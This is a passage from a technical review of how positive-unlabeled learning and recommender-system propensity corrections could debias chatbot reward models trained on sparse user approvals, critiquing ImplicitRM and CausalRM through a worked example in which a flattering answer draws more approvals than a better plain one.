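They set the class prior by trial and error. The classifier labeled everything a failure when the prior was too low and everything a success when it was too high. A prior of 0.5 worked best in the lifting task. The prior should rise during training as the agent succeeds more often, but they kept it fixed. A company that retrains its chatbot would face the same problem, because each new version may satisfy a different share of users.

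Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, trained robot-arm agents entirely on recorded attempts, a setup closer to learning from a feedback log. Each of their four tasks had 8,000 recordings, of which about 25% were successful. They nevertheless fixed the prior at 0.5. The table shows average total reward on two of the tasks.

| Training reward | Slide | Stack banana |
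|---|---|---|
| 1 for every demonstration and 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward model without PU correction | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward model with PU correction | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The PU correction helped even though the prior was about twice the true success rate. A classifier that can detect whether a robot completed its task is less sensitive to the prior than one that has to predict people's tastes. The researchers also ensured constant propensity by giving each successful recording the same 1-in-16 chance of being selected as a demonstration. Constant propensity isn't guaranteed when users decide for themselves when to press a heart.

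Xu and Denil also derived a loss for data that include some known failures, though they didn't test it. A company could use this loss to combine thumbs-up, thumbs-down and silence, but it would have to assume that the thumbs-down votes were a random sample of dissatisfied reactions. That seems unlikely if mildly disappointed users rarely vote.

### Relaxing the constant-propensity assumption

*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) describes constant propensity as both the most widely used and the most restrictive constraint in PU learning. Other recent work tries to weaken this constraint.

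*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) allows e to vary between examples. It shows that each kind of example's share of the labelled positives is its share of all positives multiplied by e/c, where c is now the average propensity. In the two-answer example, e/c is 0.44 for the plain answer and 1.75 for the flattering one, so the split between plain and flattering answers is 57:43 among satisfying responses but 25:75 among approved ones.

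A company that knew both ratios could reverse the distortion with inverse propensity weighting, which is used in recommender systems. But calculating e requires dividing the approval rate by r, the satisfaction rate that the reward model is supposed to learn. Wang and colleagues try to estimate e and r together in their work on copying and liking.

*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* replaces stricter assumptions about labelling with a more general one that avoids estimating e for every example. Calibrating the threshold, the score above which a classifier predicts yes, can correct many yes-or-no decisions. On its own, though, it would not correct the ranking of the plain and flattering answers, because it doesn't change which one scores higher.

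Another approach is to assume constant propensity only within groups. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* does this for a model that writes X-ray reports. When radiologists re-examined a set of images, they found that the original reports had left out 14 of 32 enlarged hearts but only 16 of 142 cases of fluid around the lungs. A single labelling rate wouldn't fit both, so the researchers gave each finding its own prior and labelling rate. They also split findings by location and severity because doctors often leave out subtle ones.

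For each finding, they edited a generated report into one version that mentioned it and one that didn't. They then trained the model on these pairs with a positive-unlabeled version of the DPO loss. The model detected more of the findings that reports had omitted, both on partly simulated data and on real X-rays that experts had checked.

The plain and flattering answers respond to the same question, so grouping chatbot responses by topic would not separate them, while grouping by style would. The correction would then give the right scores of 0.8 and 0.6. But the company would first need the class prior for each style, and those priors are the same 0.8 and 0.6. The correction would therefore add nothing to the comparison between styles, although it could still help rank different answers within a style.

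Ma and colleagues moved further from the original theory in their method for imitating one person's writing. Their unlabelled data are other people's texts and contain none of that person's writing, so they reinterpret the class prior as a coefficient for how much that person's preferences overlap with other people's. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tried, including KTO and BCO, but the proof that the PU loss is unbiased no longer strictly applies.

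*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive--Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses PU learning to audit language models that judge other models' answers, with human-checked preferences as the labelled positives. Unlike a company with a feedback log, an auditor can satisfy the constant-propensity assumption by choosing at random which judgments to have checked.

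## Correcting for unequal response rates with methods from recommender systems

A recommender system predicts which songs, videos or products a person will like from what that person and others have rated, played or bought. Most of its data come from people who chose to respond, and they respond to some items more readily than to others. The standard PU correction failed in the example of the plain and flattering answers because of unequal response rates like these. Recommender researchers have worked on this problem for about two decades, and their main remedy is to give more weight to responses that people were less likely to give.

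### Ratings of chosen and assigned songs

LaunchCast, Yahoo! Music's internet radio service, let listeners rate the current song from one to five stars. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2006 survey that asked listeners to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. The paper compares these ratings with those the same people had given during normal use. Its main analysis covers the 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten of the 1,000 songs.

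High ratings were far less common among the assigned songs. Participants rated the same song both times in about 1,700 cases across the study, and the two ratings agreed well. The difference therefore came mainly from which songs people had rated, not from a change in how they rated.

The ratings of assigned songs show how often listeners would give each number of stars. The researchers compared these with the ratings from normal use to estimate the chance that a song had a rating, given what the listener thought of it. They also asked participants how often they rated songs they hated, liked and so on. The table matches those opinions, in order, to the numbers of stars.

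| Opinion of the song | Participants who said they rated such songs often or very often | Estimated chance that such a song had a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hate (1 star) | 90% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (2 stars) | 87% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3 stars) | 63% | 2.7% |
| Like (4 stars) | 98% | 6.3% |
| Love (5 stars) | 99% | 22.5% |

Listeners were 16 times as likely to have rated a song they loved as one they hated, yet most participants said they often rated songs they hated. Some may have overstated this. But LaunchCast also chose songs to suit each listener's earlier ratings, so people rarely heard songs they hated. The percentages in the last column combine the chance of hearing a song with the chance of rating it once heard.

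Marlin and colleagues then trained two models on the normal ratings and tested them on the assigned songs. A model that ignored selective rating was wrong by 1.21 stars on average, while one that used the five estimated chances was wrong by 0.71. The researchers had estimated those chances from 400 other participants, who each rated ten assigned songs. The improvement was much smaller when the model learned the chances itself, starting from these estimates. It tended to assign two stars to almost every unrated song.

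Testing only on voluntary ratings can also lead a company to pick the wrong model. In *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, Marlin and Zemel (2009) found that a model that ignored selective rating predicted ratings best on songs that listeners had chosen to rate, but models that accounted for it did better on songs that listeners were assigned to rate.

### Three ways to treat silence

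LaunchCast collected low ratings, but many recommender systems record only what people watch, click or buy, so their designers have to decide what a missing action means.

One answer is to count it as weak evidence of dislike. In 2008, Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a television recommender that gave every show a target of 1 if the viewer had watched it and 0 otherwise. Each target had a confidence weight:

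confidence = 1 + 40 × (number of times watched)

The model minimises a squared error in which a show watched once has a weight of 41 and an unwatched show has a weight of 1. If we apply the same weights to chat, the error is lowest when an answer with approval rate m scores 41m / (1 + 40m). The plain answer (m = 0.008) then scores 0.25 and the flattering one (m = 0.024) scores 0.50. Weighting has the same effect as resampling, so it raises both scores but still wrongly ranks the flattering answer higher.

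Another approach compares pairs of items. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, trained recommenders directly for ranking, on the principle that an item a user has interacted with should score above one the user has not. *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (2021) gives the loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(score of the chosen item − score of the other item)

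This is the Bradley-Terry loss used for ordinary reward models, except that nobody has compared the two items. Drawing both items from the same user's history largely removes the effect of differences in how often people react, but not the effect of style. If a user approves of the flattering answer and not the plain one, the pair counts in favour of flattery. This happens about three times as often as the reverse, so the trained model would give the flattering answer a 75% probability of being preferred.

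The third approach treats a click as the joint result of two events. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, assume that a user clicks on an item if the item is relevant and the user has been exposed to it:

P(click) = P(relevant) × P(exposed)

This has the same form as approval = r × e, with exposure replacing the willingness to react. Unlike the confidence weights and the pairwise loss, it lets the second factor vary between items, so it can in principle correct the order of the two answers.

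Recommender researchers have also returned to methods with a single class prior. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Implicit Feedback via Weakly Supervised Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not treat silence as negative. It estimates the prior by finding the closest overall match between the positive examples and the unlabelled ones. The method improved recommendations on three datasets, but it is unbiased only if the prior is accurate. For chat, even the true prior left the plain and flattering answers in the wrong order.

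### Dividing by the chance of a response

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) brought inverse propensity weighting, a method from survey sampling and medical statistics, to recommender systems. The method divides each recorded observation by the probability that it would be recorded, so a rating with a 5% chance of being recorded counts as 20 ratings. That rating contributes 20 times its value 5% of the time and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution equals its true value.

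To test this, the researchers filled in a table of movie ratings so that they knew every value, then revealed about 5% of the ratings, with low ratings the least likely to be revealed. They used the revealed ratings to judge several sets of predictions. Two of these sets wrongly predicted five stars for the same number of movies, but the true ratings of those movies were one star in the first set and four stars in the second.

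| Mistake in the predictions | True average error, in stars | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars for one-star movies | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Five stars for four-star movies | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

Without weights, the worse predictions seemed much better because most of the one-star ratings that would have shown their errors were missing, and weighting corrected the order.

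The method requires every possible rating to have some chance of being recorded. Thumbs votes meet this condition if some dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, but hearts don't, since no weight can make up for negatives that never appear. Saito and colleagues therefore use a modified loss. If a is 1 for an approved response and 0 for a silent one, and p is the model's score, then

loss = (a / e) × (−log p) + (1 − a / e) × (−log(1 − p))

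This works like the PU risk estimators, except that each response has its own e instead of a shared labelling rate. The average of a/e is r, so the loss is lowest when the score equals the share of users who were satisfied.

With the true propensities, the two answers finally come out in the right order:

- Plain answer: 0.008 / 0.01 = 0.8
- Flattering answer: 0.024 / 0.04 = 0.6

### Adding a second model

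The weights are only as good as the propensities behind them. Doubly robust estimation adds a model that predicts what each silent user would have said. Suppose g is the predicted probability that a user is satisfied, v is the assumed voting rate, and y is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The estimate is an average in which

- users who did not vote count as g
- users who voted count as g + (y − g) / v

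The votes correct the model's errors, and each vote also represents similar users who did not vote. The corrections average to zero if g is accurate, whatever the value of v, and they remove any error in g if v is accurate.

For example, suppose the flattering answer satisfies 60% of users, and 4% of users vote on it whether they are satisfied or not:

| Assumed voting rate | Predicted satisfaction | Estimate from weighting alone | Doubly robust estimate |
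|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (correct) | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| 2% | 60% (correct) | 120% | 60% |
| 2% | 70% | 120% | 50% |
| 8% | 70% | 30% | 65% |

*StableDR* (Li, Zheng and Wu, 2022) describes doubly robust methods as the dominant approach to selective ratings. When both inputs to these methods are wrong, the resulting error depends on the product of the two mistakes, so it is often small.

The protection disappears if satisfied and dissatisfied users vote at different rates and the company doesn't know it. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with the flattering answer, and 4% of satisfied users vote on it but only 1% of dissatisfied users do. Then 2.8% of all users vote, and 86% of the votes are positive, as in the earlier example. A model trained on those votes predicts 86% satisfaction. The prediction and the measured voting rate both match the log, but the doubly robust estimate is still 86%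 instead of 60%.

As with any log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, collecting more votes would not reveal the mistake. *A Semi-Synthetic Dataset Generation Framework for Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that recommender research has rarely discussed this problem.

### Rare reactions

Inverse propensity weighting also makes estimates less precise. Saito and colleagues derive the variance of their loss, which for each response is proportional to

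r × (1/e − r)

The table shows what this means for a company that wants to estimate the percentage of users a type of response satisfied, to within 5 percentage points 95% of the time. In this example, the true figure is 80% and the company knows e exactly.

| Propensity (e) | Responses needed | Approvals among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 200 |
| 0.04 | 30,000 | 950 |
| 0.01 | 122,000 | 980 |
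| 0.001 | 1.2 million | 980 |

Meta's users gave hearts to about 0.1% of responses, so if most responses satisfied them, the last row is closest to Meta's situation. Meta tested each chatbot version on at least a million prompts, which is nearly enough to estimate one overall average. But a reward model has to learn how satisfaction varies across thousands of topics and styles, and that many prompts would not be enough.

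In a training batch of 1,000 responses with r = 0.8 and e = 0.001, we expect 0.8 approvals. About 45% of such batches contain no approvals, which gives an estimated satisfaction rate of 0%. One approval gives an estimate of 100%, and two give 200%. These errors cancel over many batches, but a flexible model may memorise the few approved responses first.

The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces any propensity below a chosen minimum with that minimum. Clipping limits the weight of any one reaction, but it moves the result back towards the naive model. With a minimum of 0.02, the plain answer's score falls to 0.008 / 0.02 = 0.4, below the flattering answer's 0.6. Any minimum above about 0.013 reverses their order, and most of the range Saito and colleagues tried, 0.01 to 0.1, is above that.

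Li and colleagues instead divide the weights by their total, so no observation's weight can exceed one, and adjust the propensities to keep the estimate doubly robust. The division prevents extreme estimates, but it can't add information that a handful of approvals doesn't contain.

### Errors in the propensities

Even with unlimited data, a wrong propensity gives a wrong score. If the company assumes twice the true e, the score is half what it should be. Whether this affects the ranking depends on the errors for the other answers:

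| Assumed e, plain | Assumed e, flattering | Plain score | Flattering score | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (correct) | 0.04 (correct) | 0.8 | 0.6 | Right |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.02 | 0.04 (correct) | 0.4 | 0.6 | Wrong |
| 0.01 (correct) | 0.02 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Wrong |
| 0.005 | 0.04 (correct) | 1.6 | 0.6 | Right |

The two propensities affect the order of the answers only through their ratio. Satisfied users are actually four times as likely to approve of the flattering answer, and the company has to estimate that ratio as at least three to order the answers correctly. The margin for error is far smaller when both answers satisfy nearly everyone.

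Schnabel and colleagues are more optimistic about rough propensities. They made their estimates steadily worse and found that weighting always judged predictions at least as accurately as no weighting did. They conclude that propensities only need to be better than the assumption that all ratings are equally likely to appear. But they measured average accuracy over a large table of ratings, where many errors cancel. Training a chatbot means choosing between a few good answers to one prompt, and optimisation favours whichever answer the errors make look better than it is.

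Later work tries to make the methods less sensitive to such errors. Kweon (2024), in *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random*, argues that existing doubly robust methods rely on poorly calibrated propensities and predictions, and recalibrates both. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a more cautious method that assumes each propensity may be wrong by up to a set amount and trains the model for the worst case. If that amount were a factor of two, the plain answer's satisfaction could be anywhere from 40% to 100% and the flattering answer's from 30% to 100%. These ranges accurately reflect what the company knows, but they overlap too much to show which answer is better.

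### Where recommenders get their propensities

Saito and colleagues estimated propensities from popularity, reasoning that users are more likely to have come across popular items. They divided each song's number of positive ratings by the highest number for any song and took the square root. On LaunchCast data, with assigned songs as the test set, their method scored 20% higher than the best-known exposure model on a standard measure of the top five recommendations. Among less popular songs, though, the older exposure model was better at choosing a single top recommendation.

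The same shortcut would fail on the two chat answers because dividing an approval rate by its own square root leaves the square root, which ranks the answers in the same order. The shortcut can help with songs because popularity combines the responses of many listeners, while the model predicts what each listener likes.

For LaunchCast, Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of the assigned ratings, about 2,700, to estimate how likely people were to rate a song, depending on how many stars they would give it. Weighting with these estimates reduced the average prediction error from 1.15 stars to 0.81. For a simulated coat shop with 290 paid participants, they used facts such as a person's age and a coat's colour to predict which coats that person would rate. Weighting reduced the error only from 0.92 to 0.86. The datasets differ in other ways, but the larger gain came where the estimates used ratings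 that people had not chosen to give.

A small sample was enough for LaunchCast because the researchers applied the same five probabilities to every song. A chatbot company could likewise survey a few thousand random users and estimate one e for satisfied users and one d for dissatisfied users. That would correct for satisfied users voting more readily overall, but not for some styles of answer attracting more approval than others. To correct for differences between styles, the company would need a random sample for each style. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use a small random sample to correct both the propensity model and the prediction model.

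Companies can also create known propensities by randomising what they show. If an advertising system picks advertisements at random with set probabilities, the company knows exactly how likely each user was to see each one. Search engines randomise in a more limited way. People click less on results lower down the page, partly because they don't look at them. As *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) explains, a missing click could mean that the user never examined the result or found it irrelevant.

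To separate a result's relevance from the effect of its position, the search engine randomly swaps the first result with, say, the third. Suppose 10% of users click the same results when they appear first and 4% when they appear third. The results' relevance hasn't changed, so users must examine third place 40% as often as first. The search engine can then count each click in third place 2.5 times as heavily as a click in first place. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) used such random swaps in a test on a live search engine.

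Swaps show some users worse results at the top. To avoid this, *Unbiased LambdaMART* (2018) estimates the effect of position from ordinary clicks while it trains the ranking model. Correcting for position does not always help in practice. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a large dataset from the Chinese search engine Baidu. In the original experiments on that dataset, none of four correction methods beat a method with no correction.

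### Why randomising does not reveal a chat user's propensity

We can split the chance of a reaction into three parts:

P(reaction) = P(user sees it) × P(user likes it, having seen it) × P(user reacts, having liked it)

For recommenders, the first part varies greatly. Most people have never come across most songs or products, so when someone hasn't responded to an item, they usually haven't seen it. Saito and colleagues set the third part to 1 by assuming that users click on every relevant item they see. This is a reasonable simplification because people click to get to the item.

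For chatbots, the first part is close to 1 because the user asked the question and has usually read at least some of the answer. The third part is small and varies with style, because users gain nothing by giving a heart or a thumbs-up.

Search engines can measure how a result's position affects whether people see it, because moving the result doesn't change its relevance. A chat answer has no position to change. If a company randomly shows half its users the plain answer and half the flattering one, it knows how likely each user was to see each answer. But it still observes approval rates of 0.8% and 2.4%, and can't tell how much of the difference comes from satisfaction. Rewriting an answer in a warmer tone doesn't help either, since the tone may change both how much people like it and how readily they react. In a side-by-side vote, random placement keeps a preference for the left or right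 side from systematically favoring one answer, but it doesn't show how the people who skipped the vote would have voted.

Some recommender data are closer to chat data. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Biased Continuous Feedback* (2023) distinguishes systems that search a whole catalogue from those that rank a short list of items. The ranking systems use items that the user was shown and ignored as negative examples, which are better evidence of dislike than items the user never saw. However, a user who ignores a listed item has not chosen it, while a chat user who gives no reaction may have read and used the whole answer.

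Music that plays automatically is probably the nearest match. Dai, Shao and colleagues, in *Modeling User Attention in Music Recommendation*, studied Huawei's music app, where a song can play to the end without any response from the listener. Listeners took an action, such as like, skip or dislike, on 8.76% of songs. The rate was 55.88% when they had acted on the previous song and 4.88% when they had not. The researchers took this as a sign that attention comes and goes, so a song that plays without a response may be background music. They estimated attention and the chance of an action together, and gave less weight to songs that had probably played unheard. In a week-long test, plays and listening time both rose by more than 2%.

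A chatbot company could use the same pattern, since silence from someone who has just rated two answers is more informative than silence from someone who has never rated one. But part of the elevenfold difference may come from habitual voters, who vote often whether or not they are paying closer attention. The method also estimates only whether people were listening to a song. In chat, most silent users have read the answer, and the company needs to know what they thought of it.

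### Like and dislike buttons

How people use a rating button depends partly on what they get from it. On LaunchCast, ratings were the listener's only way to influence which songs came next. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, argue that this gave people a reason to rate songs they loved or strongly disliked, but little reason to rate songs they felt neutral about. On YouTube, by contrast, about 90% of ratings in 2009 were five stars. Marlin and colleagues expect some bias wherever users choose what to rate, and they expect its form to depend on the product's incentives.

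YouTube later offered several negative controls, including a dislike button and a "not interested" option. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, tested them for *Does This Button Work?* (2022) with 22,722 volunteers, whose data covered about 568 million videos. The table shows the share of unwanted recommendations that each control prevented. Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* gives the figures for the dislike and "not interested" buttons, and CCStartup's 2022 summary of the study gives all four figures.

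| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Removing a video from the watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

The most effective control lets users specify exactly what they want to avoid. A dislike is harder to interpret because it could refer to the topic, the speaker or one bad video. YouTube may also give dislikes little weight compared with what people go on to watch. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

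Mozilla also found that people didn't feel in control of their recommendations and tried different buttons to see what worked. One participant said, "Nothing changed." People who learn that a button does nothing have less reason to press it again, so a company that ignores negative feedback may receive less of it. Chatbot makers run the same risk if a thumbs-down has no visible effect on the conversation.

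## Estimating satisfaction and response rates together

Propensity weighting ranks the plain and flattering answers correctly, but only if the company already knows how likely satisfied users are to approve of each. Wang and colleagues developed ImplicitRM, a method for feedback such as copying and liking, to estimate satisfaction and propensity together from the feedback log alone. It is meant for cases where standard PU learning fails because equally satisfied users react more to some kinds of response than to others.

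### Four hidden groups

ImplicitRM sorts responses by whether the user liked them and whether the user was ready to react.

| Group | Liked the response | Ready to react | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Approval |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Nothing |

Every approval belongs to the first group. A silent response could belong to any of the other three, so the method gives it a probability for each.

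Two small neural networks, called heads, supply the numbers behind those probabilities. Both read the same numerical summary of the prompt and response, which comes from a larger language model that stays fixed. One head estimates r, the probability that the response satisfied the user, and the other estimates e, the propensity. The method assumes that, for a given response, readiness to react doesn't depend on whether the user liked it. Apart from a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable, the probabilities for a silent response are

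- positive and passive: r(1 − e) / (1 − re)
- negative and active: (1 − r)e / (1 − re)
- negative and passive: (1 − r)(1 − e) / (1 − re)

For the plain answer, with r = 0.8 and e = 0.01, these come to 79.8%, 0.2% and 20.0%. ImplicitRM would therefore count a silent response to this answer as about 0.8 of a success.

Training alternates between two steps. The first calculates the group probabilities from the current values of r and e. The second holds those probabilities fixed and adjusts both heads to fit them. In this second step, each silent response counts as part positive and part negative for the satisfaction head, much as in Elkan and Noto's weighting, and as part active and part passive for the propensity head.

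### The guarantee and its condition

Wang and colleagues prove that the satisfaction head's loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. An unbiased loss equals, on average, the loss the head would have if every user had stated their true opinion.

This is a strong assumption, because calculating the true probability that a silent user liked the plain answer requires knowing that r is 0.8, which is the value the method is meant to estimate. The theorem shows that the correct values fit the training procedure, but it doesn't show that training will find them or that other values would fit less well.

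Suppose the heads currently estimate r = 0.4 and e = 0.02 for the plain answer. Both are wrong, but their product is 0.008, the true approval rate. The method then gives a silent user a 39.5% chance of having liked the answer. Averaged over the 0.8% of users who approved and the 99.2% who didn't, the satisfaction head's new target is

0.008 × 1 + 0.992 × 0.395 = 0.40

The satisfaction head already predicts 0.40, so its prediction doesn't change. The propensity head's new target is 0.02, which also matches its current prediction. The same happens for any pair of predictions whose product is 0.008.

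### What the log cannot separate

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded approvals and silences as probable as possible. Under ImplicitRM's assumptions, the probability of an approval is r × e, where r is the probability that a user is satisfied and e is the probability that a satisfied user reacts. This is the naive reward model's objective with the score written as a product of two numbers. An approval rate of 0.024 could mean that 60% of users were satisfied and 4% of those reacted, or that 24% were satisfied and 10% of those reacted, and more data would not settle which.

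Every row below gives approval rates of 0.8% for the plain answer and 2.4% for the flattering one, so all the rows fit the log equally well.

| Explanation | Plain: r | Plain: e | Flattering: r | Flattering: e | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.60 | 0.040 | Plain |
| Equal propensity | 0.32 | 0.025 | 0.96 | 0.025 | Flattering |
| Equal satisfaction | 0.70 | 0.011 | 0.70 | 0.034 | Neither |
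| Heads swapped | 0.010 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.60 | Flattering |

The last row is possible because exchanging r and e leaves the total loss unchanged. The exchange turns "positive and passive" into "negative and active" and leaves the other two groups alone, so each head's loss becomes the other's. The heads also have the same size and structure and read the same input, so any solution the method can reach has a counterpart that fits equally well, with satisfaction and propensity exchanged. A company would probably notice a complete swap here, since it would imply that only 1% of users liked the plain answer, but nothing about the second and third rows looks obviously wrong.

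The final estimates depend partly on the starting values. Each update raises both heads' estimates if their product is below the observed approval rate and lowers both if it is above. If the plain and flattering answers start with the same values, the flattering one must finish with the higher estimate of satisfaction. For example, suppose both start at r = 0.7 and e = 0.02, and the method can adjust the estimates for each answer separately and refits the heads fully in every cycle. It ends with r = 0.697 for the plain answer and 0.704 for the flattering one.

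If both heads start at 0.5, they stay equal and end at the square root of each answer's approval rate, which is 0.089 for the plain answer and 0.155 for the flattering one. This has the same flaw as the popularity shortcut from recommender systems, because taking square roots preserves the order and the flattering answer still ranks higher.

Real networks are more complicated, because their starting values vary from one response to another and learning about one response changes the predictions for similar ones. Their limited flexibility might also favour some splits over others. But then a network with a different design could give a different estimate of satisfaction from the same log.

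### Test results

Wang and colleagues nevertheless report good results. They used three public datasets with full ratings: HelpSteer (ratings of helpfulness), UltraFeedback (GPT-4's overall scores) and PKU-SafeRLHF (ratings of harmfulness). They split the ratings at the median into positive and negative, hid some of the labels to imitate a feedback log, and trained each method on what remained. They hid no labels in the test data.

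The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that predicts the average every time. The doubly robust method is the stabilised version from Li and colleagues. The two reduced versions of ImplicitRM each lack one part of the full ImplicitRM method.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive reward model | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Stabilised doubly robust | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.695 |
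| Non-negative PU | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| ImplicitRM, no silent user counted as satisfied | 0.244 | 0.446 | 0.685 |
| ImplicitRM, propensity head not trained | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.646 |
| Full ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The full method had the highest R² of all 16 methods on every dataset, but it had the lowest average absolute error only on PKU-SafeRLHF. It also beat the naive model when both were built on each of five other language models. With the largest of these, Qwen3-32B, it raised R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from the naive model's 0.613 to 0.806.

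### How the researchers simulated users

The three datasets don't record whether users copied or liked a response, so Wang and colleagues simulated those reactions. They set the probability that a user acts to 0.5^(1 − label), which is 1 for a positive response and 0.5 for a negative one. They then masked or unmasked positives at random until a chosen share, α, counted as approved.

The 0.5 doesn't affect the data, because dissatisfied users leave no approval whether or not they act. Every positive had the same chance of staying visible, so the approvals were a random sample of the positives. This is the constant-propensity assumption, under which the propensity e equals α for every response.

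The description is somewhat ambiguous. The researchers may have applied the formula to the ratings before splitting them into positive and negative, which would have made users somewhat more likely to react to better responses. Even then, the propensity to react would have depended only on quality, not on tone, length or type of request.

The test therefore leaves out the problem that ImplicitRM is supposed to solve, because the simulation doesn't make one type of response, such as a factual answer, more likely to draw a reaction than another. When this propensity is constant, standard positive-unlabeled (PU) methods are already unbiased if they have the right class prior. ImplicitRM's lead over non-negative PU must come from something else, such as better tuning or a poor estimate of the prior in the PU method.

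For a more relevant test, the researchers could use the same datasets but label each response as warm or plain in tone, keep 40% of the positives among warm responses and 10% among plain ones, and check whether the method still ranks responses correctly. This would reproduce the fourfold difference in propensity from the two-answer example but give the method many more approvals to learn from.

The simulated reactions were also far more common than real ones. The lowest α Wang and colleagues tried was 0.1, so one satisfied user in ten reacted. If most of Meta's responses satisfied users, only one or two in a thousand satisfied users sent a heart.

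### Why R² can rise without better ranking

R² penalises a model for giving scores on the wrong scale, and under constant propensity the naive model's scores are α times what they should be. In a test where half the responses are positive and every model separates them perfectly from the negatives, the naive model scores positives at α and negatives at 0. Its ranking is perfect, but its R² is 1 − 2(1 − α)². Replacing each score with its square root leaves the ranking unchanged and raises R² considerably.

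| Share of positives approved (α) | R² of the naive score | R² of its square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

ImplicitRM ends up at the square root when its two heads start out equal. It can therefore show a large gain in R² even if it has learned nothing about which part of the approval rate is satisfaction. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on UltraFeedback, where ImplicitRM's lead over the naive model shrank from about 0.65 at α = 0.1 to 0.10 at α = 0.9. Their other two measures, average absolute error and root mean squared error, also depend on scale. A ranking measure, such as AUROC against the full labels, would have been more useful for judging a reward model.

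The reduced versions of ImplicitRM are hard to interpret too. In one, the researchers assumed that no silent user liked the response. Every silent response then counts as a complete negative, and the satisfaction head's loss becomes identical to the naive model's. The two should have scored about the same, but this version did much better, with an R² of 0.446 on UltraFeedback against the naive model's 0.146. Across the three datasets, this unexplained gap accounts for 56% to 80% of the full method's lead over the naive model. Perhaps the two models had different training settings, or the researchers' code differed from their description.

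In the other reduced version, they stopped the propensity head from learning. Performance fell, and they concluded that propensity varies between responses. But a head fixed at the wrong value would lower performance even if the true propensity were constant, as it seems to have been here. They could have tested for variation by comparing the full method with a version that learned a single propensity for all responses.

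### Safety after policy training

Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train two small policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. For each prompt, the policy generated four responses and the reward model scored them. After 20 training steps, another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged how often each policy replied safely to harmful requests.

| Safety test | Qwen2.5 7B, naive reward | Qwen2.5 7B, ImplicitRM | Qwen3 4B, naive reward | Qwen3 4B, ImplicitRM |
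|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 83.8% | 92.6% | 90.8% | 98.2% |
| StrongReject | 90.1% | 97.1% | 92.2% | 98.7% |
| WildGuardMix | 76.5% | 88.3% | 80.9% | 89.7% |

The safety gains are better evidence for ImplicitRM than R² is. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt and, in its standard form, divides by the spread of their scores, so multiplying every score by the same number has no effect. The gains suggest that ImplicitRM's reward model also ranked responses better than the naive one in these experiments.

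The gains may not carry over to real feedback. The hidden labels came from ratings of harm, so the simulated users in effect approved of safe replies, including refusals. Real users rarely reward refusals, as Meta found with hearts. The judge also counted every refusal as safe, so a policy that refused everything would have scored 100%. Wang and colleagues didn't report whether the trained policies still answered harmless requests.

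### CausalRM

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, March 2026) proposed a related method for clicks, copies and upvotes. It addresses two problems with user feedback. Some recorded reactions don't match what the user thought, and users are more likely to react to responses they feel strongly about. CausalRM corrects for the first with a loss that models how errors arise, and for the second by weighting each reaction by the inverse of the probability that the user would react. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024) had already combined the two corrections for recommender systems.

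CausalRM defines propensity as the probability that a user gives feedback on a given response, whether or not they liked it. A company can measure this directly. In the earlier example with two buttons, 280 of 10,000 users voted on the flattering answer, so the propensity was 2.8%. But weighting every vote by 1/0.028, like the doubly robust estimate, doesn't account for satisfied users voting more often than dissatisfied ones, so it still puts satisfaction at 86% instead of 60%.

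The correction for errors needs to know how often users press the wrong button, and the votes don't reveal that either. At least three explanations fit the same 280 votes:

| Explanation | Users satisfied | Satisfied users who vote | Dissatisfied users who vote | Dissatisfied voters who press thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
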